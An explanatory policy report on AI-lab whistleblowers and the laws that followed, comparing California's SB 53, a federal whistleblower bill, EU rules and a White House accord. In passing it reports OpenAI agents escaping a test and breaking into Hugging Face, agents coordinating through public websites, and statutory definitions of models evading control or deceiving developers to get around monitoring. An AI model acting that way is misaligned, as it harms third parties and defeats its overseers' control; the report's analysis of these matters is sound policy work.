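Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving the company in 2021. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on them on 13 September. She identified herself on the TV programme *60 Minutes* on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. The documents included Facebook's own research on how Instagram affected teenage girls, so senators could question the company about its findings without relying on her word. Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram within two weeks of the first story.

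Congress did much less than the reception at the hearing suggested it would. In February 2022 the subcommittee's two senior members, one from each party, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have given platforms a duty to protect children. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

European legislators moved faster, and Haugen addressed several of them, but their bills predated her disclosures. The European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in 2020, and the British government had published a draft online safety bill four months before the first story based on her disclosures. The table gives the time from the first public warning in each case.

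| Case | Measure | What happened | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General Electric | California's limit on new reactors | Passed, June 1976 | 4 months |
| General Electric | Proposition 15 | Voters rejected it, June 1976 | 4 months |
| General Electric | Federal protection for nuclear workers who report problems | Passed, November 1978 | 2 years 9 months |
| Haugen | California's design code for children's services | Passed, September 2022; a judge blocked it a year later | 1 year |
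| Haugen | EU Digital Services Act | Passed, October 2022 | 1 year 1 month |
| Haugen | UK Online Safety Act | Passed, October 2023 | 2 years 1 month |
| Haugen | Kids Online Safety Act | Senate passed it, July 2024; no House vote | Stalled after 2 years 10 months |

Two cases are too few for a rule, and historians picked them because something happened afterwards. Still, having a bill under way seems to have mattered more than keeping the public interested. California's reactor law and the two European acts all began before the warnings that people now associate with them. Work on the Senate bill that Haugen's testimony helped to inspire began only after she testified. Almost three years after her testimony, 91 senators voted for the bill, but the House wouldn't take it up.

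## Did the warnings lead to legal protection for whistleblowers?

The warnings contributed to one state law and one federal bill. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or their managers. The federal bill would protect far more people, but Congress had not passed it by early December 2026. Its sponsors justify it by citing restrictive contracts like those OpenAI used. Neither measure protects people who take their warnings straight to the public, as most of the people in this history did.

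### What Washington did in 2024

The unnamed whistleblowers who complained to the SEC in July 2024 could rely on a specific rule. The SEC forbids companies, including private ones, to impede anyone who wants to tell it about a possible breach of securities law. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* sets out what they alleged about OpenAI's agreements:

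- The agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep violations confidential.
- Staff had to give up the rewards that the government pays to successful whistleblowers.

In September 2023, the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million to settle SEC charges that, among other things, it made departing employees declare they had filed no complaints with the government before it would pay them money they were owed. OpenAI's threat to vested equity closely resembled this practice. Still, the SEC doesn't seem to have taken any public action against OpenAI, which says it has fixed the agreements.

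On 22 July five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Sam Altman about OpenAI's treatment of critics and its promise of computing power for safety research. Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office had obtained the complaint to the SEC, sent his own letter on 1 August. Altman answered on X that OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. The original pledge covered only work on controlling superintelligent systems, so the new one was much easier to meet.

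On 17 September, William Saunders appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee with three other former insiders: Helen Toner, who had voted to fire Altman while on OpenAI's board; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. Saunders testified that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

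Eight months later, Grassley and five colleagues introduced a federal bill that would protect people who report security lapses through which someone could steal advanced AI. That provision closely matches Saunders's evidence, but the sponsors don't seem to have credited him. The original sponsors also included Schatz and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee that heard Saunders. Counting Grassley, half of the six sponsors had already dealt with OpenAI's former staff or their complaints.

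### California's first attempt

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, before the public resignations at OpenAI, so the warnings can't have prompted it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. It would also have protected staff who reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. This protection would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on those risks.

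Insiders were late to defend California's SB 1047. In August 2024 William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo publicly criticised OpenAI for opposing the bill. On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of frontier labs asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, arguing that labs could feasibly test their most powerful models for severe harms and put reasonable safeguards in place. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, so their employees who signed were publicly contradicting them, which took more nerve than signing the 2026 letter that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed.

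Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. The staff letter had failed, but Newsom asked a group of academics to advise him on frontier AI. In their June 2025 report, they supported whistleblower protection and suggested it might extend to good-faith reports of danger where nobody had broken a law.

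By then Wiener had a smaller bill, SB 53, which began mainly as whistleblower protections and a plan for public computing power. After the report came out, he added requirements to publish safety information. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* records votes of 29 to 8 in the state senate and 45 to 7 in the assembly. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto.

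California's legislature did not mention the resignations or the staff letters in SB 53. In the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lawmakers credit the governor's report and testimony at legislative hearings, without naming any witnesses, and describe whistleblower protections as "key instruments to increase transparency". *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025), however, presents the protections as a response to concerns raised by employees of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

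Booth is probably right about the whistleblower chapter. California had already shown with SB 1047 that it would legislate on AI without a resignation to prompt it, but the events of 2024 best explain a bill built around staff who want to speak up. Newsom's advisers had more influence than those events did on the duties to publish safety information.

### Who SB 53 protects

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, which includes the main frontier labs. Its special protections apply only to a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a model escaping control and killing or injuring someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

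Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The narrower eligibility matters because engineers who build models may notice a problem before the people who test them do. It also gives employers some control over who qualifies, since they write their own job descriptions. The law doesn't cover contractors, and its definition of who is eligible doesn't mention former employees.

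Employees outside the group covered by SB 53 have to rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older provision that protects workers who report breaches of law and that SB 53 expressly preserves. An engineer outside this group could therefore safely report that a lab had broken SB 53's own rules, but would be in much the same position as before when reporting a danger that broke no rule.

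Covered employees may report two kinds of thing. One is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

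1. given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
3. evaded the control of its developer or user.

(A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count towards the $1 billion.)

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents involved two dangers on the list, an autonomous cyberattack and escape from control, but it doesn't seem to have injured anyone or caused anything like $1 billion of damage. A safety researcher who had foreseen it would have needed to argue that the same weakness could lead to something far worse. That argument is reasonable, since the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but a worried employee would prefer not to depend on it.

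The other kind of report, about a breach of the act's transparency rules, is usually easier to make. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee can report that the lab skipped a test promised in its framework without having to estimate casualties. As with Anthropic's internal channel, though, the lab writes the framework, and it can lawfully weaken its promises as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

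Covered employees can report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list doesn't include journalists, followers on X, or California legislators, although the Attorney General may pass reports on to the legislature. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Directors and officers see these reports each quarter, except any that accuse them personally.

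The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from lawful federal government activity. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. So it offers almost no protection to someone who shares Alex Turner's objections to the Pentagon's use of Google's models.

### Burden of proof and remedies under SB 53

Whistleblowers often lose because they can't prove why their employer punished them. SB 53 makes this easier. The employee only has to show that the protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. California's general whistleblower law already uses this test, and SB 53 extended it to reports of danger.

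Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the lab would have dismissed the employee anyway. Under the ordinary standard in civil cases the lab would win. Under SB 53 it should lose, because 60% is well short of clear and convincing. (Courts don't attach exact percentages to these standards.)

An employee can ask a court for an order stopping the retaliation before trial by showing reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The court must also consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend the order. An employee who wins may recover legal fees and can also seek remedies under other laws. The act's penalties of up to $1 million, which only the Attorney General can sue for, apply to failures to publish, report or follow safety plans, but not to retaliation.

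Luskin (2025) criticizes the act in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but credits it with protecting internal reports and requiring labs to tell staff about their rights. Those are useful gains, since many people in a lab won't know that they can report concerns to the Attorney General. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of reports from covered employees, which should give the first public evidence of whether anyone uses the law.

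### The federal bill

Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. Its sponsors were three Republicans, including Grassley, and three Democrats. The bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions.

*Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), an announcement from Senator Chris Coons's office, cites as a reason for the bill severance and nondisclosure agreements that "create a chilling effect on current and former employees" who want to share information with the government. The release from Senator Chuck Grassley's office gives his 2024 letter to Altman as background. This is the best evidence that insiders influenced any of the legislation, but it points to the people who exposed the contracts, not those who warned about superintelligence.

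Grassley's staff have become more careful about the accusation in some releases. One refers to the agreements of "some" AI companies, and *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* refers to their "alleged use". That release also reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to back the bill.

The table compares it with SB 53.

| | SB 53 | Federal bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
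| Employers | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Almost any business that pays people for work |
| Workers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Dangers | Catastrophic risks, as defined above | Failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security |
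| Security lapses | Only if they amount to a catastrophic risk or a breach | Any lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| Breaches of law | The act's own transparency rules | Any federal law, if the breach is related to AI |
| Who may receive a report | State Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, some colleagues |
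| Remedies | Court orders, legal fees and remedies under other laws | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal fees |

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" is the most important part of the U.S. Senate bill because it would let an employee report a danger even if the activity is lawful. The "right to warn" signatories thought ordinary whistleblower law didn't cover such reports. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the law protecting federal employees has used the phrase for decades, and that courts haven't read it as requiring a catastrophe. They also note that most state laws protect only reports of illegality, with New York an exception.

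The bill uses the same burden of proof as SB 53, borrowed from a law that protects airline workers. A worker must first complain to the Department of Labor, normally within 90 days under the airline procedures, and can go to federal court only if the department hasn't issued a final decision within another 180 days. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) mentions a six-year time limit, but that limit applies to lawsuits, not to the initial complaint. Someone who took a year to find a lawyer could therefore be too late, unless Congress sets a different deadline.

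Under the bill, workers could not sign these rights away, and employers could not force them into private arbitration, an issue SB 53 doesn't address. But the bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, so a lab might argue that an employee acted unlawfully by handing over trade secrets to expose a danger that breaks no law. Current federal law gives people immunity for confidentially showing trade secrets to officials when reporting a suspected violation of law. It doesn't clearly cover reports of danger alone, a gap the bill's sponsors could close by adding a sentence.

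The bill also offers no reward. Legal 500 contrasts it with the SEC's programme, which can pay people who report securities fraud. A safety researcher whose shares may be worth millions would still risk a lot by reporting, in return for the right to get their job back.

Giving information to Congress already carries some risk of retaliation. In July 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley asked Meta about two employees, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, who allege that the company dismissed them after they anonymously gave his committee information about child safety, according to his office's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026). Their case isn't about frontier models, but it suggests that an employer may be able to identify an anonymous source.

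### Four cases under both measures

The table applies both measures to four people as if each measure had been in force at the time and each person had worked in California. (SB 53 was in force for everyone except Kokotajlo.)

| Person | What they did | SB 53 | Federal bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Refused to sign the exit agreement, then criticised the company in public | Might have made the agreement unlawful, but no protection for public criticism | Could not have signed away his right to report, but no protection for public criticism |
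| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Published a resignation letter | Covered by his job, but not for the letter | Covered, but not for the letter |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Posted a thread on X | Probably not covered by his job | Covered as a former employee, but not for the thread |
| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI, January 2026 | Objected to a product inside the company | Probably not protected | Possibly protected |

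Kokotajlo's case is the closest to what the sponsors had in mind, but neither measure would clearly have saved his equity. Under SB 53 he would first have had to show that a governance researcher was responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, which is plausible. OpenAI's agreement would then have been unlawful if it stopped him going to the authorities, as the SEC complainants alleged. But OpenAI could have added a sentence permitting reports to the authorities and still made him choose between his equity and the right to criticise the company in public. The federal bill has the same gap because it bans retaliation for giving information to officials and managers, not for refusing to sign a contract.

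He would have had a much stronger case if he had taken his worries to a regulator first. If OpenAI had then cancelled his equity for doing so, the federal bill could have applied, because it bans discrimination in the terms of "post-employment".

Sharma ran a team that built defences against bioterrorism, so he would easily count as a covered employee. His letter contained no allegation that either measure could protect, and nobody is known to have punished him for writing it. The measures would have mattered only if his remark about values referred to something specific. If he had seen Anthropic depart from its published safety framework, for example, he could have told the Attorney General or used the anonymous internal channel, and the company could not lawfully have dismissed him for doing so.

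SB 53 probably doesn't cover Coxon, because he worked in pretraining. The older California law would have protected him if he had reported a breach of SB 53, but he told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He also gave up his unvested shares by leaving, which is different from an employer taking them away.

The federal bill would cover someone in his position, and he could have told a senator what he posted on X. The danger he described would have been serious enough, but he would have had to explain what was specific about it and how Anthropic was failing to respond, which might have been hard given his own account. The bill concerns what one employer did, so a warning that a whole industry is moving too fast doesn't fit it easily.

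Beiermeister is the only one of the four known to have been dismissed. She is also the only one whose known objection went through a channel that both measures recognise. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired her within weeks of her raising child-safety concerns. (The company attributes the dismissal to sexual discrimination, which she denies.)

SB 53 wouldn't help her much, because an erotic chat feature does not plausibly threaten 50 lives in one incident. She might do better under the older California law, if she had reason to believe the product would break a law protecting children and told a superior so. The federal bill would offer the widest protection, because it covers internal reports about AI deployment and has no casualty threshold. She would still have to persuade a court that she reasonably believed the danger to children was substantial and specific.

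If she managed that, the timing would help her argue that her objections contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her over the discrimination complaint alone. It might well succeed, but outsiders don't know what evidence it has. The bill's advantage is that someone who could see that evidence would decide the case.

### Grassley's attempt in September 2026

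Coxon's resignation drew a broader reaction in Congress than earlier warnings had, including from lawmakers who don't often engage in debates about AI, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Grassley's bill was already written and had support from both parties. In late September he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, Legal 500 reports.

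A senator who uses this procedure asks the chamber to take up a bill immediately. The bill can then pass without debate or a recorded vote, but a single objection is enough to stop it. According to the Congressional Record, nobody objected when Senator Gary Peters asked to take up a different whistleblower bill, for people who work on federal contracts, and the Senate immediately began considering it.

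Grassley's attempt to fast-track his bill failed. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. His was probably one of them, which would mean that members of his own party stopped it. Senators may object to fast-tracking a bill because they oppose it, want to amend it or have an unrelated dispute, so the objection is weak evidence of how a full vote would go.

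In June, Grassley and Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. By early December that bill was almost finished. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include three measures on chip exports, but she does not mention whistleblowers, so her report doesn't settle what happened to the amendment. If Congress leaves it out and doesn't pass the whistleblower bill separately by early January 2027, the whistleblower bill will expire with the current Congress and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

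Any new attempt to pass the whistleblower bill would start in a friendlier Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Democrats seem keener on AI regulation in general, though the bill has never been partisan. So far, the difficulty has been getting a vote on it.

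### The House proposals

In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft bill that would protect whistleblowers and set rules on audits and incident reports, according to Semafor. Sayidali and colleagues discuss a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, which is probably the same text. They think it gets many things right, including protecting whistleblowers who report internally or externally, but they prefer Grassley's bill.

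Trahan and Obernolte formally introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) summarises the bill's audits and enforcement powers but doesn't mention whistleblowers, so it's unclear whether the bill still includes the protections.

The draft could also have weakened protection Californians already have. It would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, and SB 53 gives way to federal law wherever the two conflict. A court would have had to decide whether a rule about retaliation counts as a law on model development. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan has since been reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. States could then protect more people than Congress does, but Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by the end of November.

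### Europe's rules came first

The European Union's protections did not result from the resignations of 2024. Its whistleblower directive dates from 2019, and negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, before the public resignations at OpenAI began. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to reports of violations of the act.

The directive covers more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff. They need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. The directive also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once someone shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had a justified reason for its actions. The law may protect disclosure to the public in some circumstances, as the European part of OpenAI's policy acknowledges.

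The directive protects only reports of breaches of EU law, a limit similar to the American one. But the AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among them. A lab that neglected that risk could therefore be breaking EU law, though the same conduct would be legal in most of the United States. A researcher who reported the neglect would have a fair claim to protection under the directive.

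The European AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language and receive messages about their report through a secure inbox. At first the Commission could offer only confidentiality under the AI Act, because Article 87 didn't apply until August 2026. The Commission doesn't seem to have credited any AI insider when it opened the channel, or to have published figures on how many people have used it.

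A researcher in San Francisco can write to the AI Office, but protection against dismissal comes from European countries' national laws, which generally apply to people who work in Europe. Someone dismissed in California would have to rely on California law. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would give Google DeepMind's staff little basis for reporting the Pentagon contract.

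Google DeepMind is based in London, outside the EU. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger, whether or not anyone has broken a law. It can also protect disclosures to the press in exceptionally serious cases. On paper, the act comes closer to what the "right to warn" signatories wanted than anything the warnings have produced in the United States, but no British court or tribunal seems to have applied it to a warning about a frontier model.

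## Did governments or companies change how AI is developed?

American law on how companies build AI had barely changed by early December 2026. Congress had passed no law on this, and the White House had a voluntary accord with six companies. California enacted rules for AI auditors the day after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, but its legislature had approved them before he posted his warning. The warning drew more politicians into the debate and probably affected when some executives spoke up. Most of the measures that followed dealt with AI agents breaking into other people's systems, which lawmakers had started working on in July.

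### What was already under way

The Trump administration was asking to see new models three months before Coxon's post. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes an order of 2 June that asks companies, which may decline, to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. On 4 August the White House brought in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about the rules, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

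House members introduced two bills on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would make developers of the most powerful models submit to independent audits. According to WLRN, the commerce secretary could also suspend a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their AI systems. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, and a company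 that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day.

It would probably not have applied to the break-in that led to it, though, because it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and ran on a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

On 3 September, five days before Coxon's thread, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a plan to ban superintelligence permanently. They introduced it as a bill in both houses later that month, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems and continuing to run when someone tries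 to switch it off. Some existing models can arguably do at least one of these, so the ban's reach would depend on how many criteria a model had to meet.

California's legislature passed the state's two auditor laws at least eight days before Coxon's thread, so they were not written in response to it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed them afterwards, on 9 September. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* explains that the legislative session ended on 31 August, after which Newsom had 30 days to sign or veto bills. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* reports that legislators voted "overwhelmingly" for the main bill, SB 813, in the words of the nonprofit that sponsored it. The thread could have led Newsom to sign sooner, but he signed several child-safety bills the next day and may simply have been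 working through the bills awaiting his decision.

California's AI auditing laws are also fairly mild. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that they regulate auditors but don't require labs to be audited, although an audit can reduce a company's liability for harm. From January 2029, anyone auditing an AI system for compliance with state law must register. Auditors may not assign anyone who was responsible for the audited work at the company in the previous 12 months, so a safety researcher who had just quit couldn't audit their old team. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the software industry's trade association opposed both bills because national and international standards were still developing.

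### The first week in Washington

Some lawmakers who responded to Coxon seldom speak forcefully about AI. A Reuters report in The Korea Times lists several Democrats, including Patty Murray, the party's senior member on the Senate committee that allocates federal money, and two possible presidential candidates, Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly. Fewer Republicans joined them. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to call a special session on AI. Ted Cruz of Texas said on the talk show *The View* that he was writing legislation on "catastrophic risks" with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

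Work on Cruz's bill also began before the resignation. Thune told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", and WLRN traces it to a bill that he and Klobuchar introduced in 2023. A draft became public the following week. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would give AI companies a legal duty to guard against harm from their models, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

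Two senators wrote to OpenAI that week. Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked about the Hugging Face break-in, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked about reports that OpenAI's agents had used public websites to coordinate with each other. Coxon's resignation drew statements rather than letters, perhaps because Coxon had not described a specific event to ask about.

Johnson said on 13 September that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. He had a point, since the House had one week left before its election recess and a bill written in response to a viral post would probably have been bad. But Congress already had bills to work from. Two had been before the House since July, and Thune's had existed in some form for almost three years.

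Trump went further on 14 September and called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as a reason to distrust them, but it could equally be a reason to believe them, because executives don't normally ask for rules that would ruin their own companies. His suspicion would be better founded if only their smaller competitors would struggle to meet the rules they wanted.

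His argument about China is harder to answer. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, he said later that month that "whoever wins super intelligence wins," and he expected no second place. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the danger would remain and the United States would have less say over it. The staff who signed the July letter wanted an international effort for the same reason. AI safety was on the agenda for Trump's talks with Chinese officials in late September, though Understanding AI wrote beforehand that the two sides weren't close to a deal. Axios reported that they agreed to a continuing dialogue, which doesn't by itself limit what companies in either country may build.

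Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, backed the calls for a pause. The EU's rules on loss of control and the British government's early access to OpenAI's models both came before Coxon's post.

### Executives who asked for rules and a slower pace

On 9 September, the day after the thread, OpenAI supported California's auditor laws and called on Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, meaning requirements that depend on what a model can do. According to the Korea Times, OpenAI's reasons were that its own agents had gone rogue and that AI could speed up its own development. OpenAI backed the California bills around the time Newsom's office announced that he had signed them, so its support can't have affected the outcome. Still, OpenAI had opposed California's much broader bill in 2024, and its public call for binding rules will make it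 more awkward for the company to oppose them later.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs, that companies coordinate the pace of progress and that countries cooperate. Anthropic promised to accept the evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the essay and made the same promise. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, also agreed with Amodei. WLRN calls the agreement a rare meeting of minds.

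Embedded evaluators wouldn't slow development by themselves, but they would let someone outside the company see what was happening before a model came out. A promise to slow down is weaker when it depends on rivals, because each company can wait indefinitely for the others. Understanding AI observed that some leaders were willing to slow down "especially if their rivals do the same". Without a law allowing it, companies that agreed to slow down together could also lose in court. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits against AI companies over their alleged coordination to "pace" development.

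Blaze Media credited the warnings with prompting Amodei's essay, which came four days after the thread. The timing supports that, but Amodei had signed the July staff letter about pacing six weeks earlier, so he already held the essay's main view. Coxon probably influenced the essay's timing much more than its content.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six company leaders signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The leaders of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each signatory promised four layers of checks:

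1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or getting into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

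The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to the text, "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that it has no penalties and doesn't settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. An auditor the company picks and pays has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has the same problem, but there the law at least sets the standards. Crowell & Moring compares the accord with the voluntary commitments President Biden obtained from similar companies in 2023, and notes that many developers already had internal safety teams. The external auditor and the board committee are therefore the parts most likely to change what a lab does.

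None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI or how capable its models may become. Two weeks after calling for a slower pace, Amodei said at the signing that "Whoever wins AI, wins" and that the country could win safely, according to Mint's *Trump signs 'morally binding' agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*. A company leader standing beside the president is unlikely to contradict him, so this is weak evidence that Amodei had changed his mind, but it does show which view the accord expresses. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's choice to work with the companies instead of regulating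 them.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names its other leaders). The force's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due 120 days later, around 1 February 2027. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gave the force a role in enforcing the accord.

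The force took on something like that role anyway. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the force met the signatories on 3 December and they accepted a timetable. Each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The timetable doesn't make the accord enforceable, but anyone will be able to check in the new year whether a company has hired an auditor.

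### New bills after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and more detailed bills followed. On 10 November Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make the voluntary review in Trump's June order compulsory. Developers would have to show covered models to the National Security Agency before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological or radiological abilities. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model.

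*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader proposals that were under consideration by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, so the June review may be harder to refuse in practice than on paper. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

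The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and the Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. It would also let CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a set level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the first bill to address the pace of AI development directly, which makes it the closest Congress has come to what the July letter asked for. Most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, which is a long time on Coxon's timetable.

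Some proposals would also apply to individual staff. Crowell & Moring reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards. The penalties could give a worried engineer a strong reason to refuse an order to do either, but they could also discourage someone who had already obeyed one from admitting it to the authorities.

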